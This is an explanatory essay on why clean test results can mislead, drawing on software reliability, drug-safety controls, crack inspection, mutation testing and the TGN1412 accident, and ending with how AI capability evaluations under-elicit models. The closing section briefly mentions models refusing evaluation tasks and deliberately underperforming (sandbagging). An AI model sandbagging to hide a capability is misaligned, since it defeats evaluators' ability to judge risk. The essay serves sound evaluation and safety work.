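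Faster testing shortens the wait for some systems. If a computer handles one input a day in service and a laboratory can check an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second in service, so checking them at that laboratory speed would save little time.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If a method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success on the next attempt at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

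One response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to have separate protection. By the rule of three, about 30,000 clean demands could support a failure rate of one in 10,000. Aviation regulators instead set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice falls far short of demonstrating the required reliability.

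Some readers took the 1993 argument to mean that testing can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. They also noted that a protection system for a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

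### Kaur's boundary for AI evaluations

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Kaur applied the same arithmetic to AI red-teaming. Kaur claims that the application is new, but not the mathematics. The harm rates in the preprint are assumed rather than measured.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model, that it gives harmful answers to a fraction p of the prompts or to a smaller fraction rp. With r = 0.5, the question is whether the rate is p or half of p. Each clean prompt multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − rp), so n independent clean prompts have the likelihood ratio

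[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

If p is 1%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.07, which lowers a 20% prior to 1.8%. If p is 0.1%, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.77, which lowers the prior only to 16%. To lower the ratio to τ, the tester needs about −ln τ/(p(1 − r)) clean prompts.

Kaur bases τ on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The ratio must then fall to 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

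If N is the largest number of prompts anyone can afford, the same formula gives the lowest rate for which a clean benchmark can meet the standard:

p_min ≈ −ln τ/(N(1 − r))

Kaur sets N at 100,000. Even if a clean result only has to halve the odds, p_min is about one in 72,000, and no benchmark of feasible size is large enough for rarer harms. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because estimates of those rates are disputed and measurements are scarce.

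The boundary depends on the assumptions. Requiring a tenfold reduction in the odds raises it to about one in 22,000, while comparing p with a rate of zero instead of half of p lowers it to about one in 144,000. With 100,000 prompts, neither change makes it possible to rule out a harm that occurs once in a million prompts. Counting borderline answers as harmful can also help, because it raises the rate that the test has to detect.

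Kaur also checked the size of eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the rate is 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. This comparison is rough because the suites do not all measure harmful answers. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

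### A clean sheet against a single failure

According to Kaur, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. The likelihood ratio for exactly one harmful answer in n prompts is (1/r) · [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1). A ratio below 1 favours the lower harm rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher. The following ratios are for 520 prompts and r = 0.5.

| Higher harm rate, p | Ratio after a clean sheet | Ratio after one harmful answer |
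|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The clean result changes the odds more than the harmful answer does if p is above about 0.13%, and less if p is below that.

When p is 1%, a single harmful answer favours the safer hypothesis. A model with a rate of 1% should give about five harmful answers in 520, and one with half that rate should give two or three, so a single one fits the lower rate better. A single harmful answer counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a result with no harmful answers only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

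The comparison also concerns how often a model causes harm. If the question is whether it can produce a dangerous output at all, one such output that testers can reproduce is nearly conclusive. Kaur treats this as a separate question, on which any number of clean runs has a ratio close to 1 if the output is rare enough.

### Prompts that are not independent

All these calculations treat each prompt as a separate trial. In practice, people who write benchmarks often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

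1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, a clean sheet would then put the upper limit near 2% instead of 0.57%.

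According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were more harmful than a refusal. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users, because the card does not give the total number of harmful responses.

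A human attacker who adapts each prompt to the last answer runs a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts if p is 0.1%. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but they show why improving a test can be a more efficient way to gain evidence than lengthening it.

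Even if prompts are independent, they may not resemble the requests a model receives in use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. If a model gives harmful answers only to kinds of request that a benchmark leaves out, adding a thousand more prompts like those already in the benchmark will not reveal the problem.

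### Why repetition cannot cure a blind spot

The rule of three assumes that every run could show the failure. If a battery needs 30 hours to catch fire, a 24-hour test cannot show the fire. BASF set off 20,000 uneventful blasts at Oppau, but these could not reveal the danger of a fertilizer it had not yet made. Testers often don't know whether their test is incapable of showing a failure, but they can allow for that possibility.

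Let b be the chance that the test cannot show the failure at all, and let q be the chance that each run shows it if the test can. If the hazard is present, the probability of n clean runs is

b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^n

As the number of runs grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at b. The following table assumes that the prior chance of the hazard being present is 20%, that q is 50%, and that a safe system always passes.

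| Clean runs | Chance of the hazard, no blind spot | Chance of the hazard, b = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 7.0% |

The odds can fall from the prior of 0.25 to no lower than 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, a probability of about 7%. After five runs, further runs barely lower them. To get the chance of the hazard down to 1%, the tester would have to reduce b to about 4%. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar shift in software by 2011. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate very long tests, so the main doubt became whether developers could trust the software that ran the tests and the method of judging each output.

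More agreement can make a conclusion *less* certain. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled a police line-up in which each witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start and every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, and it starts to fall after the first few witnesses. Witnesses in a fair line-up often miss even a guilty suspect, so a long run of unanimous identifications suggests that the line-up is biased.

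The same thing can happen in a safety test that sometimes gives false alarms. Suppose the test in the table gives a false alarm on 10% of runs with a safe system when it is working, but never gives any alarm when it has its blind spot. The chance of the hazard then falls to about 10% after five clean runs, but rises to 12% after ten and almost 20% after 50. By then the tester should suspect the test, because a working one would almost certainly have given at least one alarm.

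A calculated probability also holds only if the argument behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues think one flaw in 1,000 may be optimistic, citing an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

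A second, independent argument reduces this doubt, as does a second kind of test. If two tests each have an independent 30% chance of a blind spot, the chance that both miss the hazard is 9%. This lowers the minimum chance of the hazard from 7% to 2.2%. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the teams. Two tests of the same hazard could share a blind spot for similar reasons.

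### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Some evaluations compare two groups, and a negative result then means that the difference between them was not statistically significant. Comparing two rates takes much more data than setting a limit on one. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts can rule out a harm rate of 1%, but that an evaluation needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another (0.5% against 1%).

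Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a randomized trial whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a demanding biological procedure. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence.

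The difference was far from significant, but this doesn't show that AI gave no help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was uninformative on this point because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Statisticians call this chance *power*, the sensitivity of a comparison. If the false-alarm rate is the usual 5%, the negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling against no effect. A reader who thought the two equally likely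 before the trial should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. By a standard approximation, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Other results from the trial lean towards a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Because completion was rare, they also combined the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

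Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" beginners' completion of complex procedures. The main result is too imprecise to support that conclusion, since its interval includes a more than twofold increase. The combined estimate is a better basis for an upper limit, because it uses far more of the data and makes an effect above about 2.6-fold unlikely. That is still little reassurance for anyone who would worry about a twofold increase. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small and caution against using it to estimate the worst case for leading AI models.

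## How to check that a test would have caught the failure

A power calculation gives the sensitivity a test should have if everything works as planned, so it can't reveal a disconnected sensor. To find out whether the test works, testers have to run it on something they know is dangerous and see whether it responds. If they have nothing suitable, an outsider can at least look for gaps in the design.

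### A positive control inside the test

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an established one, and patients do equally well on both. The new drug may be as good as the old one, or neither drug may have worked in this trial, perhaps because patients skipped their tablets or would have recovered anyway. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but a trial that finds none needs other evidence that it could have detected one. The guideline applies the same reasoning to trials meant to show that a drug causes no harm.

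Researchers who test drugs for effects on heart rhythm check that their study could detect a effect by including a drug whose effect is already known. The *QT interval* is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to discharge and recover electrically at each beat. Some drugs lengthen it, which can set off a dangerous rhythm called torsade de pointes. Drug trials seldom produce a case of this rare rhythm, so developers measure the interval instead, corrected for heart rate (QTc). In a typical study, healthy volunteers receive the new drug at an ordinary and a high dose, a placebo, and the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which is the drug with the known effect. A single 400 mg dose lengthens the interval by about 10 to 14 milliseconds (ms) after two to four hours.

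The new drug's result counts as clean only if the same study also detects the control. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) gives the thresholds. Each limit in the table is one end of a two-sided 90% confidence interval, and so is also a one-sided 95% limit.

| What the study measures | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New drug, largest average effect | upper limit below 10 ms |
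| Any control | lower limit above 0 ms |
| Control with a larger effect, such as moxifloxacin | lower limit above 5 ms |
| Control with an effect near 5 ms | estimate close to 5 ms |

Regulators begin to worry at about 5 ms, so a study has to show that it could detect an effect of that size.

Random measurement error is unlikely to produce a false pass here, because it widens the confidence interval and makes it harder for the upper limit to stay below 10 ms. The control protects against errors that shrink every effect. Suppose the software that reads the heart traces misses half of any lengthening. A drug that adds 12 ms then appears to add 6. With a margin of 3 ms either way, its upper limit is 9 ms, so it passes. But moxifloxacin's 12 ms also appears as 6, with a lower limit of 3 ms, so the control fails and the drug's pass doesn't count.

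FDA also expects the control's effect to have roughly its usual size and timing. If the effect is so large that even a poor study would detect it, analysts can look at the hours when it has faded to nearly 5 ms.

The positive control can still give false reassurance because moxifloxacin lengthens the QT interval within hours. Some other drugs lengthen it by changing how cells make or transport proteins, or by building up in heart muscle, and their effects may not follow the concentration in the blood. A study that detects moxifloxacin's effect at three hours may end before one of these effects appears.

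Under the October 2026 guidance, developers can leave out the control if they have data at a sufficient multiple (commonly twice) of the highest exposure expected in patients, allowing for factors such as kidney disease and interactions with other drugs. If they reached the highest expected exposure but had a good reason not to go higher, laboratory and animal evidence of low risk can make up the difference. Without a control or that supporting evidence, FDA is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect. It accepts only that an upper limit below 10 ms makes a true average effect of 20 ms unlikely.

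Doubling the exposure makes a real effect larger and easier to detect, but it doesn't prove that the equipment detects anything, so the guidance requires recordings as good as those in a dedicated study.

### Planted cracks and the 29-of-29 rule

To measure how sensitive their inspections are to cracks in aircraft and spacecraft, engineers prepare specimens with cracks of known size, mix them with sound ones, and have inspectors examine them all without knowing which is which. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on aircraft structures, describes using the results either to fit a curve to detections over a range of crack sizes or to demonstrate a detection rate at a single size.

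The curve gives the *probability of detection*, or POD. AFGROW defines it as the proportion of all cracks of a given size that the system will detect when representative inspectors use it on the real population of parts in a defined environment. A common choice of curve is

POD(a) = 1/(1 + (a₅₀/a)^k)

where a is the crack's length, a₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply detection improves with size. Suppose a₅₀ is 1 mm and k is 3.17.

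| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10% |
| 1 mm | 50% |
| 1.5 mm | 78% |
| 2 mm | 90% |
| 4 mm | 99% |

The crack size with a 90% probability of detection, here 2 mm, is called a₉₀. Because the curve comes from a limited number of specimens, engineers usually also calculate a₉₀/₉₅, a somewhat larger size at which they have 95% confidence that the probability is at least 90%. AFGROW notes that no practical size has a 100% chance of detection, so designers use the reliably detectable size. They assume that a crack that large is already present and check that it won't grow to failure before the next inspection.

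Demonstrating detection at a single flaw size takes less work. A method described by NASA requires inspectors to find the flaws in all 29 of 29 specimens with flaws of the target size. If their true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Because this is below 5%, a perfect score shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. With 28 specimens the chance would be 5.2%, which is too high. This is the calculation behind the rule of three, applied to missed flaws instead of failures. A plan that allows one miss needs 46 specimens.

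The rule also rejects many good inspectors.

| True probability of detection | Chance of finding 29 out of 29 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 98% | 56% |
| 99% | 75% |

An inspector who finds 95% of cracks will fall short of a perfect score, and so fail, more than three times out of four, and may want to retake the test. Retakes make it easier to pass by luck. An inspector whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 21% chance of at least one perfect score in five attempts.

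A perfect detection score also means nothing if the inspector calls every part cracked. Koshti (2019), a NASA engineer, describes recording false calls on unflawed material as well as hits and misses. He says to limit false calls because of cost and schedule. False calls also make a clean inspection less informative, as with the gas fitter's frothing brush.

The result depends on how closely the specimens resemble the real part. A machined notch is cheaper to make than a fatigue crack but may produce a different signal, because its faces stand apart while those of a crack can press tightly together. Koshti (2017), in *Reliably Detectable Flaw Size for NDE Methods that Use Calibration*, treats detection data from cracks and notches separately. His simplest case, cracks in flat plates, uses one set of data, but cracks in parts with complicated shapes need three. Inspectors may also behave differently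 in a demonstration, where they know that some specimens contain cracks, than in a hangar, where they may examine hundreds of sound parts in a row.

Detection figures also go out of date. According to a NASA article, the agency's standard flaw sizes for X-ray inspection still came from tests on film five decades earlier, although X-ray equipment had become digital. Engineers couldn't tell from those figures how well the digital equipment performed, and suspected that spacecraft designers were adding unnecessary weight to allow for cracks it could have found. *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for producing new figures.

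### Planted faults in software

Programmers can do the same with their tests. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus in place of a plus. It then runs the existing tests on every altered copy, or *mutant*. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, the tests would have missed that fault.

Suppose a controller should switch off a heater when the temperature rises above 60 °C, and its programmer tests it at 20 °C and 80 °C. Together the two tests run every line of the program, and both pass.

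| Change to the program | Result at 20 °C | Result at 80 °C | After adding tests at 60 °C and 61 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above 60" becomes "below 60" | fails | fails | killed |
| The switch-off command is deleted | passes | fails | killed |
| "Above 60" becomes "60 or above" | passes | passes | killed |
| "Above 60" becomes "above 75" | passes | passes | killed |

The original tests kill two of the four mutants, a *mutation score* of 50%. One of the survivors would let the heater run up to 75 °C. The two extra tests raise the score to 100%.

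Some changes don't affect what the program does. In a loop that counts up from 0 in ones, "stop when the count reaches 10" and "stop when the count is 10 or more" are equivalent, so no test can kill that mutant. No general procedure can identify every such mutant, and any that are missed make the score look worse than it should.

The score can also overstate how well the tests catch faults. The tool puts small slips into the program, but many serious faults come from misunderstanding what the program should do. If the heater should have switched off at 50 °C, both the program and its tests are wrong, but the tests can still score 100%.

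An older method, *fault seeding*, uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 12 real faults and 40 of 50 planted ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the program probably had about 15 real faults, of which three remain. But if real faults are harder to find and testers caught only 40% of them, there were about 30, and 18 remain. A planted fault is unlikely to be as hard to trigger as the rare ones that Littlewood and Strigini described.

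### Reproducing the TGN1412 accident

After an accident, testers have a ready-made positive control. They can put the same material through the same tests and, if it passes, change the tests until it fails.

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein designed to bind to one particular target, that the company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. It bound to CD28, a molecule on the immune system's T cells. A T cell normally needs a signal through CD28 and another through a separate receptor before it multiplies, but TGN1412 could activate T cells without the other signal. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London were the first people to receive it. All six developed a life-threatening *cytokine storm*, a flood of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Two other volunteers, who received a placebo, were unaffected. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues described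 the six volunteers' treatment in intensive care in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*.

A contaminated batch could have explained this, so a British government laboratory, NIBSC, tested the trial material. The slides *Severity of the TGN1412 trial disaster cytokine storm correlated with IL-2 release* (Stebbings, 2015) list the results. The material was uncontaminated and correctly made up. It again passed the standard laboratory tests for inflammation, and it did not harm the immune systems of macaque monkeys at doses from 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, which the volunteers had received, to 50 mg per kilogram. Like the charcoal from the MSC Katrina, the material had passed the same tests twice, so the tests themselves were at fault.

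Stebbings and colleagues then changed how they exposed human white blood cells to the antibody (*"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, 2007). *Perspective of using in vitro models to understand immunotherapy-induced cytokine release syndrome* (Perkins, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews the six arrangements Stebbings's group tried.

| Arrangement of TGN1412 | Did human cells release cytokines? |
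|---|---|
| Dissolved in the liquid around the cells | No |
| Dissolved, with a second antibody that binds to it | No |
| Coated wet onto a plastic dish | No |
| Dried onto the dish | Yes |
| Held on the dish by another antibody dried onto it | Yes |
| Dissolved, above a layer of human blood-vessel cells | Yes |

The cells generally reacted when TGN1412 was fixed to a surface and not when it was dissolved, but one surface coating failed, and the dissolved antibody worked when blood-vessel cells were present. Fixing the antibody to a surface probably matters because it has to be held in place to pull many CD28 molecules together on the T cell. Perkins and colleagues suggest that cells lining the blood vessels may help to hold it in the body.

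Macaque blood did not react even when the antibody was dried onto plastic. Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, traced this to a group of experienced T cells that carry CD28 in humans but not in macaques, so raising the dose 500-fold could not make up for the missing target. The animal studies may still have given some warning. *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, a review, notes that macaques had released low levels of cytokines in the original studies and argues that this should have prompted more caution.

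Reproducing an accident doesn't prove how it happened, because more than one change to the test may produce the same failure. Another group got white blood cells to respond to *dissolved* TGN1412 by first growing them packed closely together, as they are in a lymph node. *Impact of Human FcγR Gene Polymorphisms on IgG-Triggered Cytokine Release* attributes this response to an increase in one receptor on neighbouring immune cells. A laboratory testing a new antibody has to choose between these methods without knowing which one resembles the way that antibody might cause harm.

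A test that scientists adjusted until it caught TGN1412 is certain to catch TGN1412, just as the Duke cancer model was almost certain to fit the samples its developers had kept. Scientists therefore have to try the test on other antibodies, including harmless ones. Eastwood, Bird and colleagues (2013) did this with a range of antibodies already used as medicines. According to *Cytokine release syndrome and cancer immunotherapies*, the version of the test that dries the antibody onto plastic tends to give false alarms, with cytokines appearing even for antibodies that rarely or never cause the syndrome in patients.

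The accident still changed practice. According to *Living in LALA land?*, recommendations from an expert group led by Gordon Duff had a considerable effect on later first-in-human trials. Perkins and colleagues report that the FDA now suggests testing a broader range of immune therapies with the arrangements that Stebbings and colleagues tried. Some laboratories go further and grow the blood-vessel cells from the same donor's blood, because a stranger's cells can provoke an immune response of their own and hide a weak reaction to the drug. TGN1412 returned to human trials at a much lower dose under the name TAB08, as *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* describes.

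### Raising the severity until something fails

Testers who find no failure can increase the heat, load, dose or amount of material until something fails. This proves that their set-up can produce and detect the failure, and the level at which it occurs shows how much margin there is. Oven tests on baskets of material in several sizes work this way.

If the conditions of use lie outside the range that testers can cover, they have to extend the trend. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know how long a rubber seal will last at 60 °C, where failure would take years. It runs one seal to failure at each of 100, 110, 120 and 130 °C, and finds that the logarithm (to base 10) of the lifetime falls in a straight line as the temperature rises. The standard error of the line at temperature x is

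s · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter of individual results around the line, n is the number of seals, x̄ is the average test temperature, and the sum runs over the four test temperatures. Here x̄ is 115 °C and the sum is 500. Suppose the manufacturer knows from long experience that s is 0.1, which means that a typical seal lasts about 25% more or less than the line predicts.

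| Temperature | The line may be wrong by a factor of (95% limits) |
|---|---|
| 115 °C | 1.25 |
| 90 °C | 1.7 |
| 60 °C | 3.1 |
| 20 °C | 6.9 |

The estimate at 60 °C is much less certain than the one in the middle of the tested temperature range, although both come from the same four seals. Spacing the tests more widely, at 80, 100, 120 and 140 °C, reduces the factor at 60 °C from 3.1 to 1.7, but the coolest test takes longer.

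This calculation assumes that the straight line continues. If a different kind of damage takes over below 80 °C, none of these tests will reveal it, and the true lifetime could be far outside the limits. UN Test N.4 went wrong with the commercial biocoal in a similar way, because its reaction slowed less on cooling than the test assumed. In its QT guidance, FDA warns that predictions above the range of concentrations studied are less reliable than those within it, and that different models can give conflicting answers from the same data.

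TGN1412's developers also extrapolated when they set the first human dose, calculating it as a fraction of the dose that had caused no harm in animals. But Stebbings and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates the human immune system most. Testing more macaques would have given a more precise estimate of the safe dose for macaques without reducing the error for humans.

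### Independent review before the result

Sometimes nobody has a dangerous specimen to try the test on, or making one would be too risky. An outsider can still examine the test's design and ask what the testers would see if the hazard were present. The outsider should do this before anyone knows the result, because people who already have a passing result have a reason to find the design adequate.

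A review doesn't measure sensitivity, but it can fix the numbers the verdict will depend on. FDA's guideline on control groups gives an example in trials meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. The *margin* is the shortfall the trial will try to rule out. Suppose past trials show that the established drug reliably helps at least 12 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does. If the margin is 20, a new drug could pass while doing nothing. A reviewer can see this before the first patient enrols and insist on a margin of 12 or, more usually, much less. In some conditions, including depression and anxiety, drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so there may be no safe margin.

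According to FDA, reviewers can judge only part of a trial's assay sensitivity in advance. They can check whether trials of similar design have regularly detected effective drugs. They can't know whether this trial will recruit the intended patients or how many will drop out, so they need to check again after it ends. Similarly, a reviewer who approved the drawings for Celotex's 2014 wall test would not have learned from them about the extra fire-resistant boards.

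Reviewers may also miss the dangers that testers miss. TGN1412 had passed the standard tests, and regulators in Britain and Germany approved the trial. *After TGN1412* (Stebbings, Eastwood and colleagues, 2012) describes the accident as a failure of regulatory science to keep pace with new biological medicines. The regulators could compare the tests with accepted practice, but that practice did not detect this danger.

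A review is therefore worth more when the reviewer thinks differently from the testers. In the earlier example, with a 20% prior and a 30% chance of a blind spot, the hazard remained at least 7% likely after any number of clean runs. If a reviewer finds and corrects half of all blind spots, that minimum falls to 3.6%. If the reviewer has the same training and assumptions as the testers and finds only one in ten, it falls to 6.3%.

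### When the control is easier to detect than the hazard

Positive controls, planted defects and past accidents stand in for a hazard the testers haven't yet met. If the stand-in is easier to detect than the real hazard, the measured sensitivity will be too high. This is the main objection to relying on controls, and the work that followed TGN1412 shows how large the error can be.

Vessillier, Eastwood and colleagues (2015), in *Cytokine release assays for the prediction of therapeutic mAb safety*, compared tests for cytokine release by how many donors each needed to detect antibodies known to cause it. The antibodies were TGN1412 and two medicines that cause cytokine release in patients, muromonab-CD3 and alemtuzumab. One test used white blood cells on a surface coated with the antibody, and another used whole blood.

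| Antibody | Donors needed, white cells on a coated surface | Donors needed, whole blood |
|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | 4 | 52 |
| Muromonab-CD3 | 4 | 4,519 |
| Alemtuzumab | 180 | 8 |

A laboratory that tested whole blood from eight donors, with alemtuzumab as its control, would get a positive result from the control but could still miss TGN1412. A test using white cells on a coated surface could instead detect TGN1412 and miss alemtuzumab. This is because the two antibodies trigger cytokine release by different routes, and each test is better at detecting one of those routes.

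*Translational strategy to support the first-in-human study* (2026) describes a whole-blood test of a cancer drug on 30 donors, with alemtuzumab as the positive control and a low-risk antibody for comparison. By Vessillier and colleagues' figures, 30 donors are more than enough for alemtuzumab but too few for TGN1412. The cancer drug works differently from both, so the test may still be suitable for it, but detecting alemtuzumab can't show that it is.

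*Graded controls* answer part of the objection. Testers use several controls of different strengths, instead of one strong control, and find the weakest they can detect. *Evaluation of a reference antibody panel for prediction of cytokine release* (Rajagopal, Ieong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a standard set of graded controls in mice carrying human immune cells. Eleven laboratories had already tried the set on human cells. It contains copies of TGN1412, muromonab and alemtuzumab, which cause severe, moderate and mild reactions, and each has a matched antibody that should cause none. Laboratories can compare the sensitivity of very different tests because they all use the same antibodies.

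Suppose a test detects a strong control 95% of the time, a moderate one 70% and a mild one 30%, with no false alarms. If the prior probability of a hazard is 20%, a clean result lowers it to 1.2% for a hazard as strong as the strong control, 7% for one like the moderate control and 15% for one like the mild control. A tester who used only the strong control would have reported 1.2% for all three.

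Cracks of several sizes give a similar scale, and so does moxifloxacin once its effect has faded to 5 ms. However, the controls have to differ in whatever makes the hazard hard to detect, and severity in patients may be the wrong measure of that. For example, alemtuzumab causes the mildest reaction of the three antibodies but is the easiest to detect in whole blood. Evaluators who use an AI model with a known capability as a control also have to ask what makes that capability easy or hard to detect.

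A hazard may also be missing from the scale. Many new immune therapies aim at targets found on solid tumours but not in blood. A blood test could detect all three reference antibodies and still pass such a drug, because the sample would contain nothing for the drug to bind to. Perkins and colleagues conclude that laboratories must change the test itself for these drugs, for example by adding tumour cells.

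## How the set-up of an AI evaluation hides a capability

A language model on its own only produces text. To test whether it could break into a computer network, evaluators have to give it a target, tools for the attack and some record of what it has already tried. These choices can change the score a great deal, and a bad one can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### From threat model to threshold

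Evaluators start with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm and how, such as a criminal gang using an AI model to break into company networks. They can't let the model attack real companies, so they choose tasks that stand in for an attack. Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges, which come from hacking competitions. The contestant gets a description and some files, and has to find a hidden piece of text called the flag.

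Next, the evaluators pick a version of the model, since developers often have several with different safety training. They write a prompt explaining the task and connect the model to a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A scoring rule turns the attempts into a number, such as the share of flags found. The evaluators compare this number with a threshold above which the developer must act, perhaps by adding safeguards before release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this comparison also involves extrapolating from the stand-in tasks to the real harm.

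*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. If it is too weak, the model scores below what it can do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. A mistake at any step can cause this.

| Step | How a capable model can score low |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Evaluators overlook a method that attackers would use |
| Tasks | Some are broken, or none resembles the real attack |
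| Model version | The model refuses, or has had no training on this kind of task |
| Prompt | The instructions are vague or suit a different model |
| Harness | The model lacks a tool, loses its notes or runs out of time |
| Scoring | The scorer rejects correct answers or counts a crash as a failure |
| Threshold | Its authors assumed a better set-up than the one in the test |

Refusals are the simplest case. Developers train released models to turn down dangerous requests, and a model that turns down ten hacking tasks scores the same as one that tries all ten and fails. Evaluators therefore often ask for a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. Redwood Research warns that even this version may underperform, because some aversion to harm remains or because it imitates what a person would say instead of working out the best answer.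 (Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out.)

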